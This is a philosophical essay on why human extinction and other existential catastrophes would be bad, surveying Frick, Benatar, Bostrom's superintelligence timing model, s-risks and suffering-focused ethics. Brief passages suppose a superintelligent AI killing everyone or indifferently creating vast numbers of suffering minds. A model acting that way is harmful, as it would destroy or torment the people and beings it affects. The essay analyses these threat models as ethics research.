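Johann Frick tries to explain why extinction would be uniquely bad without saying that we should create as many happy people as we can. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the right response to something with final value is often to preserve it rather than to produce more of it. Someone who values tigers wants tigers to survive, but doesn't have to want as many of them as possible.

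On this view, extinction is far worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, because humanity survives the war. It doesn't matter much whether the survivors' descendants number ten billion or ten trillion. This matches the intuitions of many people who are horrified by extinction but don't feel that we should fill the universe with people. It is also a good answer to Finneron-Burns's case of a peaceful last generation, since the loss of humanity is the same however contented its last members are.

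Frick's view has two difficulties. One is how to weigh humanity's survival against the interests of individual people. If the last generation would suffer badly from raising children in a ruined world, it is not obvious that they should have children to keep the species going. The other is what has the value. If it is the species, then an AI that conserved a few humans, as we conserve pandas, would preserve it. If it is our capacity for reasoning, art and love, then a tyranny that crushed those would destroy it even if plenty of humans stayed alive.

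Robert Adams's idea of a shared human project avoids the second difficulty because it is already about what people do. Bostrom quotes Adams as saying that we owe this project some loyalty, and also a respect that visitors from another planet would owe it if they understood it. Loyalty binds only those who belong to the project, as loyalty to a family does, but the respect gives even an outsider a reason not to destroy what humans are doing, which makes it closer to Frick's final value. Adams also thinks that the shape of history matters in a way that the population's total or average happiness at each moment doesn't measure. Someone who agreed with him could reject both Lenman's indifference and Parfit's arithmetic.

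Other arguments appeal to our duties to past generations. Bostrom suggests that we may have custodial duties to preserve what our ancestors passed on to us and to hand it down. Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice*, drawing on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. One attraction of this approach is that it avoids the puzzle of how we could wrong people who never exist, since the dead did exist.

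The argument that extinction would betray past generations depends on whether we can wrong the dead. Even if we can, it is hard to know what we owe them. Many of our ancestors worked for a dynasty or a church that their descendants abandoned without much guilt, so a general duty to carry on what they started can't be very strict. A duty to keep humanity going is more plausible, because nearly all of their more specific hopes depended on it. But if successive generations passed on a good inheritance for a million years, they would surely have done enough, and the argument doesn't require the inheritance to grow.

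Bostrom also argues, more briefly, that people who think morality is about satisfying preferences should want to avoid an existential catastrophe, because it would frustrate many strong preferences. People who think informed democratic deliberation should decide policy have reason to prevent one too, if he is right that most of the world would support this after reflection. He also suggests that if God made the world, God might be displeased to see us smash it. He acknowledges in a note that a believer might welcome an apocalypse that God brought about as a just punishment, though he doubts that human precautions could prevent it.

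These last arguments work much better for extinction than for other existential risks. Most people would rather not die in a nuclear war. But Bostrom thinks a permanent worldwide ban on altering human biology might also be an existential catastrophe, and such a ban would satisfy many people's preferences and might well win a vote. Many religious believers would regard it as protecting God's work.

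Bostrom also argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. This is convincing, but because the argument is about the wrongness of killing, it doesn't establish whether extinction would be bad if people gradually stopped having children.

### People who would welcome it

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. His argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. When someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. When someone never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss the pleasure. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is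 always a harm, however good the life.

Benatar defends the asymmetry by pointing to judgements it explains. Most of us think it is wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer terribly, but not that couples have a duty to create happy children. We are sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but we don't grieve for the happy Martians who might have existed. Critics reply that other principles explain these judgements without making every birth a harm. One could say, for instance, that absent pleasure and absent pain are both neutral when nobody exists, but that a miserable person, once created, has a complaint. That seems more plausible than concluding that a long and joyful life with one headache was a misfortune.

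Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, and opposes the first because he thinks death is a serious harm to people who already exist. He would therefore condemn Parfit's nuclear wars, although he wants humanity to end. He also accepts that the last generation would have a hard time without younger people to support them, and thinks this may be a reason to phase humanity out gradually. People who prioritize preventing suffering over other values can reach a similar view of extinction without accepting his asymmetry.

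In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, a short 2018 essay in the New York Times, Todd May suggests that our extinction might make the world better because of what humans do to other animals through climate change, habitat destruction and factory farming. He still thinks it would be a tragedy, because human reasoning, science and art would disappear. He also treats whether there should be humans in future as a separate question from whether people now alive should die, since those people have a great deal to lose.

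May's conclusion could change if people stopped farming animals and began to protect wild ones. The balance might then favour human survival, and a humanity with that potential would be worth preserving for the animals' sake. No reform would satisfy Benatar, because he objects to any life that contains any pain at all. Few people agree with either of them. In three surveys in the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues found that between 6 and 10 per cent of participants thought extinction within the next century would be good, 21 to 27 per cent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and about two-thirds thought it would be bad.

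### What people alive today stand to gain

A person-affecting view treats extinction as a disaster for the people it kills. Bostrom has argued for more than twenty years that such a view doesn't necessarily favor avoiding even a small risk of extinction, because people alive today might also gain enormously from new technology. He made an early version of the argument in 2002, when he remarked that an eighty-year delay before posthumanity could count as an existential disaster for people alive today.

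In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that for an ordinary utilitarian, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. He thought utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of this conclusion. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would deprive people alive today of around forty years of life each. He considered that a very large disaster, but of broadly the same order as continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one major concern among several. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, they have far more to lose. They need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they die, so for them speed matters as well as safety.

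Two decades later, Bostrom (2026) quantified this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and asks when they should want someone to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than we are. He suggests that launching it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since everyone alive is going to die anyway.

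His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to one in three, or to two in three if life would also be twice as good.

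The next model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of disaster today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ is the current yearly risk of death (1 in 40) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year. According to the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should then wait 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and not at all if it starts at 5 per cent.

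Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the formula gives a risk at launch of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the initial risk. With these figures, the best time to launch in this model is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year who would otherwise have had a good chance of a very long life, and the two effects cancel out.

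Bostrom finds that if people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the waits in these examples lengthen from 9.4 to 11.3 years and from eight months to 2.6 years. If safety research goes fastest once a complete system exists to study, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation, because real decisions would have other effects and because he left out the interests of future generations to limit the paper's length.

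Critics in the online discussion of the paper objected mainly to that omission. One argued that caring less about future people than about present ones is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive has a good life, and that hardly anybody holds the second view. The same critic complained that Bostrom often writes as though his conclusions held all things considered. Bostrom replied that he had put the restriction in the title, and that it is normal for philosophers to work out what follows from a respectable theory, as he had done for the impersonal view in his earlier work. Both have a point, since the paper states its assumptions explicitly but readers can easily overlook them when they see a phrase like "acceptable risk".

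Another critic found a more revealing problem in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the probability of disaster to also represent the expected *fraction* of humanity that dies. Suppose someone could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. The average is 42 years, slightly more than 40, so the model favours the killing, which almost everyone would call an atrocity. If the survivors are chosen at random, each person now alive has the same prospects as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies. But anyone who gives even a little weight to humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, because some people are certain to survive the massacre. This is Parfit's comparison again. A person-affecting theory that only adds up life-years implies that the massacre and the gamble are equally bad.

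The objection damages the model, but not necessarily person-affecting views in general. Someone with such a view can also believe in rights, and hold that nobody may impose a large risk of death on others without their consent, whatever the average. They could also accept Scheffler's point and count the loss of successors as a harm to the living, although that would add little in a sudden disaster.

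Bostrom admits that if a treatment for ageing seemed likely without superintelligence, people could wait much longer, perhaps fifty years, for AI to become safe. A critic also points out that he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although that likelihood could change his results more than most of the variables he examines.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Present people's interests can also support much greater efforts to prevent catastrophe. If the loss of the future is as large as longtermists say, it would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument that demands this of its citizens. But they think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports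 spending far more than governments do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

Governments commonly value reductions in risk by what people will pay for them. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, and a programme would cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme would save 340,000 lives in expectation, worth 3.4 trillion dollars at that price. That is far more than a cost of 100 billion dollars, even though the calculation counts only Americans alive today.

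This is probably the most widely acceptable argument for reducing the risk of extinction, since governments already use the same method for road safety and air pollution. But it requires a reasonable estimate of how much a programme reduces the risk, which is much harder to make for an AI disaster than for a dangerous junction. The method also gives extinction no extra weight, so a disaster that killed every American would count the same whether or not anyone survived elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley would let governments add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, so a public that shared Frick's or Ord's concerns could spend more.

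It isn't clear how much more the public would want to spend. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American in one survey thought 11 per cent of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction, compared with the 2 per cent they believed was being spent. In the same survey, 63 per cent agreed that it should be governments' highest priority. But when a different group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Teaching some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its severity made no difference to how highly they ranked extinction. People seem to agree readily that preventing extinction is important when they aren't asked what they would give up for it.

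The cost-benefit argument and Bostrom's timing model both start from the premise that the lives of people now alive matter. They reach different conclusions because Bostrom adds the possibility of living for centuries. A cost-benefit analyst who thought superintelligence could make such long lives possible would have to count them as a benefit, and might then oppose some precautions the same method would otherwise support. So the disagreement is largely about what the technology can do and how soon.

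### From extinction to lost potential

The theories differ much more over the other losses that Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes. The table applies several of the theories to four cases. Most of the philosophers who hold these theories did not discuss the contented Earth or an unremovable tyranny, so the verdicts on those two cases are inferred from their principles.

| View | Sudden, violent extinction | Everyone happily stops having children | A contented Earth that never advances | A tyranny nobody can remove |
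| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totalism, if future lives would be good | An immense loss | Almost the same loss | Nearly as bad, if settling space was possible | Very bad |
| Person-affecting | Very bad for those who die | Not bad | Not bad, unless living people miss out on much longer lives | Very bad for those now alive |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Wrong because of the deaths and suffering | Not wrong | Hard to see who could complain | Wrong, because its subjects can complain |
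| Frick's final value | Destroys something precious | Destroys it too | Little or no loss | Depends on what makes humanity valuable |
| Adams's shared project | Ends the project | Ends it too | Limits science but leaves much else | Ruins most of it |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | Bad for those who die, but prevents later harm | Good in the long run | Prolongs the harm | Prolongs and worsens it |

Every philosopher in the table has some objection to sudden extinction, and even Benatar would want to stop the killing. The agreement weakens if extinction is painless and voluntary, because on some of the theories extinction is bad only for what it does to living people, who would then have no complaint. This partial agreement confirms part of Bostrom's claim, since these philosophers could all support a programme to prevent engineered pandemics, though for different reasons, and some would prefer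 to spend the money elsewhere.

Moral theories give the least support to the view that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe. If humanity lived contentedly on Earth for as long as the planet lasted, but never went further, a totalist would consider this a failure on nearly the same scale as extinction. Frick could regard it as a success, since humanity would last as long as its planet, and Adams could at least call it a good partial success. Scheffler's cancer researcher would have all the successors she needs to find her work worthwhile.

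A person-affecting theorist can agree with the totalist that stagnation would be bad only if people now alive would otherwise benefit from the technology, and Bostrom's 2026 figures show how much they might lose. If a safe superintelligence would otherwise arrive tomorrow and give everyone alive another 1,400 years, a permanent ban would leave them with only 40. Each would lose 1,360 years, which is 97 per cent of what they would lose by dying at once. On Greaves's threshold of 90 per cent, applied only to people now alive, the ban would be an existential catastrophe. But even where both theorists regret stagnation, they would disagree about what to do, because the totalist would be willing to wait a thousand years for a safer launch, and everyone now alive would die before then.

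Tyranny is the most widely opposed form of lost potential because it harms the people who live under it, and they can complain about it. But even tyranny is a complicated case for the strictest person-affecting view. As in Shiller's pollution example, people born under the regime a century later might never have existed without it, so it would not have made them worse off unless their lives were not worth living. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the strict view rather than to excuse the regime. They would then be accepting that a future can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, and would need some other reason to say that the loss of good future lives counts for nothing.

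## Does the category still work if preventing suffering matters most?

Bostrom's definition puts an empty future and a horrific one in the same category. Humanity would lose its potential if a virus painlessly killed everyone tomorrow, and also if an unbreakable regime spent a million years torturing trillions of people. To someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most, these outcomes have little in common, because the virus would leave nobody to suffer while the regime would cause suffering on an enormous scale.

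*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the milder views, it takes several hours of joy to make up for an hour of equally intense misery, while on the stronger ones no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) mentions more radical ideas that he and Magnus Vinding discussed in an earlier introduction to the subject, including that positive well-being doesn't exist. He doubts that anything has positive value, but says that people can give suffering special importance without going that far. They also don't need to agree with Benatar that coming into existence is always a harm.

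### Risks of astronomical suffering

People who hold these views often work with a different category, *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk article *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". They criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk because it "lumps together" such events with extinction.

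"Significant" here means significant relative to the suffering we should already expect in the future and could do something about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017) instead requires the suffering to vastly exceed all the suffering that has ever existed on Earth. The two standards can give different results. Suppose we already expect the future to contain a billion times as much suffering as Earth's past. An event that added a thousand times Earth's past suffering would meet the second standard, but it would increase the expected total by only one part in a million.

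*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, divides s-risks into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some large goal, agential ones are harms that someone powerful causes on purpose, and natural ones involve no agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the incidental example of a superintelligent AI that fills space with worker robots or simulates Earth's history for research, without caring whether the minds it creates suffer. An agential s-risk could arise in a conflict if one side threatened to create suffering because it knew the other side was compassionate. Natural s-risks have a precedent in wild animals, whose evolution has produced a great deal of misery without any agent intending it.

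The table compares the two categories.

| Future | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies painlessly and nothing replaces us | Yes | No |
| Machines without consciousness replace us | Yes, a flawed realisation | No |
| A technologically mature civilisation keeps most of its minds in agony | Yes, a flawed realisation | Yes |
| 10²⁵ beings suffer in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones | No | Yes |

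The last case, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a future in which only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity has achieved nearly everything it could have. But there are 10²⁵ unhappy beings, more than a quadrillion for every person alive today. Under maxipok, this future counts as an "OK outcome", so someone following that rule would have no reason to prefer a future without these victims.

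Bostrom mentions "hellish" severity in his 2013 paper but sets it aside. His category covers everything of *at least* crushing severity, so it includes both hellish futures and empty ones. Grouping them is harmless if we only want a list of ways humanity could fail, but it is a serious problem if we want to know which failures to prevent first, or whether preventing one might make another more likely.

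### When the future looks bad

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, which range from utopia to astronomical suffering. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering and on one's *normative exchange rate*, which is how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

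Suppose two people expect the future to contain 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. One thinks a unit of happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, so she values the future at 40. The other thinks it takes six units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, so he values it at 50 − 60, or −10. They expect the same future, but he thinks extinction, with a value of 0, would be better.

Greaves's formula compares the value an event removes with the value extinction would remove, and it gives strange results for his future. Extinction would remove −10 units, meaning it would add 10. If an event has to remove more than half as much as extinction would to count, the threshold is −5. The figures below are not hers, but they follow from the formula.

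| Event | Expected value afterwards | Value removed | More than −5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 0 | −10 | No |
| A reform that makes the future less bad | −6 | −4 | Yes |
| An event that changes nothing | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| A takeover that makes the future much worse | −30 | 20 | Yes |

Under the formula, extinction isn't an existential catastrophe, which he would accept. But an event that changes nothing is one, and so is a reform that makes the future 40 per cent less bad. The takeover still qualifies only because the formula includes almost everything.

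Greaves restricts the formula to cases in which premature extinction would be enormously bad, so this isn't a mistake in her paper. But the formula also becomes unreliable when the future is only slightly good. With an exchange rate of 4.9, the same future is worth 1, and the threshold is 0.5. An event that increased suffering by 2 per cent would lower the future's value by 0.98 and count as an existential catastrophe.

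A suffering-focused benchmark could avoid this by ignoring happiness and comparing the suffering an event adds with the suffering already expected, as the 2016 definition of s-risks does. An event that raised suffering from 10 units to 30 would then count as a disaster at any exchange rate between happiness and suffering. But painless extinction would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, so this benchmark would replace the concept rather than repair it.

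### Suffering that ends

Requiring the loss to be permanent causes a different problem. It excludes the case Greaves calls *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, in which a sadist tortures an astronomical number of people this century.

Greaves points out in a note that this loss is permanent in one sense. If we always measure the value of the future from the 2020s onwards, it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of it. To exclude the case, we have to ask at each date how much of the value from that date onwards has been lost. By 2200 the answer is none, because the rest of the future is as good as it would have been without the sadist.

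The second way of measuring makes sense if we care about what humanity can still become, but much less if we care about the victims, because other people living well later doesn't make their torture any less terrible. Greaves doesn't claim otherwise, and suggests excluding the case because it is unrealistic.

How realistic the case is depends partly on whether minds can run on computers. Bostrom notes that on a faster machine, such a mind could have the same amount of experience in much less time. A sadist with enough hardware might then cause an astronomical amount of suffering in a few years. This is speculative, but so is Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which also assumes that minds can run on computers.

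### Can anything outweigh the worst suffering?

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives an extreme suffering-focused view from premises that many people find plausible. The view is *lexical threshold negative utilitarianism*, on which some lives are so full of suffering that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives we add with it. His argument has two main premises:

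- Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many excellent lives we add to the world, the result is worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which is better.

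It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones, then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion, which contradicts the first premise. According to the second premise, any number of excellent lives would be outweighed by some number of slightly bad ones. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the excellent lives too.

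Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since we can be almost certain that at least one more person will live a tortured life. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* disputes that assessment. Someone who already gave suffering this kind of priority might well think they had learned something from the implication, and not count it against the view.

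The view doesn't strictly imply that we should welcome extinction. We could define a tortured life as one so bad that perhaps nobody will ever live it. The view is also only about which outcomes are better, so there could still be other reasons to preserve humanity, such as Frick's and Scheffler's. If we deny that all populations are comparable, the argument supports only the weaker claim that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs everything else. But Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's chance of living one would have to be less than one in 10¹⁸.

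People sometimes defend the view with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child by using her, not because her suffering outweighs everyone's happiness. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country and her suffering does nothing for Omelas, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In that version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness can't justify leaving her to suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld has the opposite reaction to a similar case, so the example is unlikely to settle the question.

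We would probably have to reject one of the main premises to escape the conclusion. A totalist rejects the first and accepts that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. To reject the second, we could give each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and always compare the totals for deep goods first. A million slightly bad lives might then score (0, −1,000,000) together, which couldn't outweigh one excellent life at (5, 0). A tortured life at (−5, −10) would be terrible, but two excellent lives would outweigh it.

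The second option also affects how we judge the world today. Mogensen notes that the United States raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and that vast numbers of wild animals die soon after birth. If these animals' lives are slightly bad and his second premise is true, they could easily outweigh everything good in human life. The two-score view rules this out, however many such lives there are. But it also implies that one excellent human life could justify any number of slightly miserable ones. Anyone who finds the argument's conclusion absurd has to accept something that sounds nearly as bad.

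Mogensen returned to these questions in an interview recorded in December 2025. In their introduction, Qureshi and Wiblin describe "a few seemingly attractive arguments" that extinction could be morally desirable, and call this conclusion very unsettling.

### Will there be more happiness than suffering?

The most common reply to suffering-focused views is that the future will probably be good on balance. Nearly everyone wants more happiness and less suffering, and technology has often improved people's lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a lot, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But it rejects the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists suggested in private. Factory farming shows that technology can make things much worse for animals, and people tend to avoid thinking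 about horrific possibilities.

It also argues that astronomical suffering could arise in many ways, so the total risk might be substantial even if each scenario is unlikely. For example, twenty independent scenarios with a 2 per cent chance each would give a 33 per cent chance that at least one happens. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but indifferent processes could also create happiness by accident, as the article acknowledges in a note. It replies that accidental suffering may be more likely, because few arrangements of matter produce anything we would value highly. This is plausible, but nobody has good evidence for a particular ratio of accidental suffering to accidental happiness.

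Even if the future contains far more happiness than suffering, only some suffering-focused views favour humanity's survival. If the ratio is a hundred to one, someone who thinks six units of happiness make up for one of suffering should want humanity to survive, but the ratio doesn't matter to someone who thinks that nothing can outweigh a tortured life. The expected value of the future can also be high even if the most likely futures are not good, since a few unlikely utopias could contain most of the expected happiness.

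### Destroying the world

According to classical *negative utilitarianism*, we should minimise total suffering. Critics object that anyone who could painlessly kill every sentient being would then have a duty to do it. Many philosophers consider this world-destruction argument decisive.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, so that total welfare increased, a traditional utilitarian should approve. This is more brutal than Shiller's proposal to replace humanity gradually, because the victims don't get to live out their lives. Knutsson concludes that traditional utilitarians can't use the world-destruction argument to show that their theory is better than negative utilitarianism unless they can explain why the replacement argument is less damaging.

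That reply is strong against utilitarians, but it doesn't make negative utilitarianism acceptable to people who reject both theories because both would permit mass murder. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Another solution is to combine concern about suffering with a ban on killing, as many people would without relying on a theory.

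Knutsson's 2025 paper takes this kind of approach, using ideas about when it is acceptable to expose others to risk. Driving fast to get an injured person to hospital slightly endangers pedestrians, but this can be justified if it saves the person from chronic pain. Driving the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. Knutsson calls the second kind of benefit a *pure benefit* because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

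He thinks that settling space to create happy lives would resemble the second drive. Future people can't consent to the risk of terrible suffering, and those who would suffer if things went badly are not the ones who would have been happy if things had gone well. In his view, a lifeless planet is not a disaster and doesn't need fixing. The deaths in a violent extinction would matter, but for the same reason as other deaths. He concludes that we should generally limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

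This avoids any duty to destroy the world, but it sets a demanding standard for people who want to save it. Almost anything that keeps humanity alive allows more people to be born, and some of them will suffer terribly. If that were enough to rule out a vaccine against a deadly pandemic, most people would reject the principle. Preventing billions of deaths is not a pure benefit, however, so Knutsson could weigh those deaths against the risk of later suffering. He would then have to say how much risk is too much, and he doesn't give a figure.

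### What the two camps can do together

In its summary, *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (Tomasik 2011) says that settling space would probably increase total suffering, but recommends working to make such a future better without opposing other people's hopes for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise urges people who want to reduce s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future. If one group paid for projects that the other paid to stop, both would waste their money.

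Totalists and people who prioritize preventing suffering could support many of the same measures. Knutsson suggests preventing wars between great powers, keeping sadistic or psychopathic people out of power, and building safety mechanisms into AI systems. He also recommends helping the victims of wars of aggression recover and defend themselves, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage such wars later. A totalist could support all of these measures because they make extinction or permanent tyranny less likely.

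Disaster shelters are a harder case. They might let a few people survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which a totalist would consider enormously valuable. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the rebuilt civilisation might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. A suffering-focused donor who shared this worry could decline to fund the shelters without campaigning against them, but could offer to help plan how the survivors would govern themselves.

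## Does uncertainty about value make survival a neutral goal?

Totalists and people who prioritise preventing suffering disagree about whether humanity's future will be good, and either side could be wrong. Bostrom argues that this uncertainty is a reason to survive, because if we don't know what is valuable, we should keep the ability to find out, which we would lose by going extinct. This is probably the best hope for a neutral case against existential catastrophe, because people can accept it without adopting anyone else's values, as long as they admit that they might be mistaken.

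### Doubt about values

Bostrom compares existential risk, a partly evaluative concept, to democracy. We can tell without making a value judgement that a black hole isn't a democracy, but some real governments are harder to classify. He suggests treating doubt about values like doubt about facts, and doubt about facts was enough to make the first atomic bomb test an existential risk.

Bostrom gives the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity but have no other significant effects on humans or any other being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. But if we are sure that losing it wouldn't be good, we have a reason to prefer that the event not happen. Bostrom concludes that something can be an existential risk because we reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad, even if it would in fact do no harm.

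The example is convincing because losing biodiversity is either bad or neutral, so there is nothing to gain by allowing it. But for someone who takes suffering-focused views seriously, extinction might destroy an enormous amount of value or prevent an enormous amount of misery. Similarly, a person torn between totalism and Knutsson's view has reason to fear both settling space and a permanent ban on it, and by Bostrom's reasoning could count each as an existential risk.

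In another of Bostrom's examples, a completely reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he says, we would face another serious existential risk, that of choosing a future that looked like the best possible one but was dismally flawed. A council of medieval bishops might have asked for a world united in their faith forever. Agreeing wouldn't have protected them from a shared mistake, and they would have done better to ask for time to think.

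Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. The introductory guide *Option value* traces the term to Burton Weisbrod's work in 1964 and a related concept to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's in 1974. Weisbrod's version applies only to people who dislike risk, but the later one isn't limited to them. If a government waits a year before flooding a valley for a reservoir, it may learn something that affects the decision. Flooding the valley is hard to reverse, and extinction is even harder to reverse.

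Bostrom lists four things he would like humanity to have before it settles on its ultimate aims:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement
- far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination
- far more advanced technology and more physical resources
- values that have not been corrupted along the way, and have ideally improved

Coordination and resources would give people more options, intelligence would help them foresee the results of each option, and good values would make them want to choose well. Bostrom doesn't think we should take the shortest route to this state. If someone discovered an enormously powerful, easily made weapon before the world could coordinate to control it, civilisation might not survive to benefit from its other advances.

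He also says in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means to commit "collective euthanasia", in case it decides after long and careful deliberation that a quick end would be better than continuing. He thinks humanity is fairly unlikely to decide this, and warns that the capability might be beneficial only if people first became wise enough not to use it by mistake. The note matters for neutrality because a pessimist who accepts it can support survival for now without conceding that humanity should exist forever.

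### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord thinks we should first reduce existential risk to a low and stable level, and then take as long as we need to work out what sort of future would be best. Humanity would commit itself to a particular future only after this *long reflection*. MacAskill has also defended the idea. In *Better Futures* (2025), he treats it as one possible form of *viatopia*, his name for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in a viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

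This is much more neutral than aiming for a galaxy full of happy people, since someone who thinks humanity should stay on Earth could argue for that during the reflection. But it is hard to arrange, because everyone, including people already sure what they wanted, would have to hold off from irreversible steps such as settling distant stars. Enforcing this might require powerful global institutions, and Bostrom warns that an authority able to monitor everyone could itself become a permanent tyranny. Some people would also reject a world where many moral views flourish. Someone who thinks false religions lead people to damnation would see it as a continuing disaster.

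Reflection also might not produce agreement. MacAskill says that people who don't believe in objective moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But two people might reflect ideally and still want different things. Each would then have reason to preserve the option of acting on their own considered views, but much less reason to leave the decision to the other's descendants.

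### What the option is worth

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. If humanity survives, its future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, while extinction is worth 0. If the future is bad, people later notice this and end it with probability *q*, which brings its value back to 0. The expected value of survival is then

½ × 100 + ½ × (1 − q) × (−100) = 50q

If nobody would end the bad future, survival is worth nothing, the same as extinction. If there is an even chance that people would end it, survival is worth 25, and if they certainly would, it is worth 50. So a person with no idea whether the future will be good or bad still has reason to favour survival, as long as there is some chance that people would end a bad future.

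This calculation assumes that people never end a *good* future by mistake. If they would do that with probability *r*, survival is worth 50(q − r), which is negative if they are more likely to end a good future than a bad one. The example also assumes that stopping a bad future brings its value back to 0, which overstates the value of survival because stopping can't undo the suffering that has already happened. A pessimist will need a much higher *q*. If the chance of a good future is only 10 per cent, survival has positive expected value only if people would end a bad one at least 89 per cent of the time.

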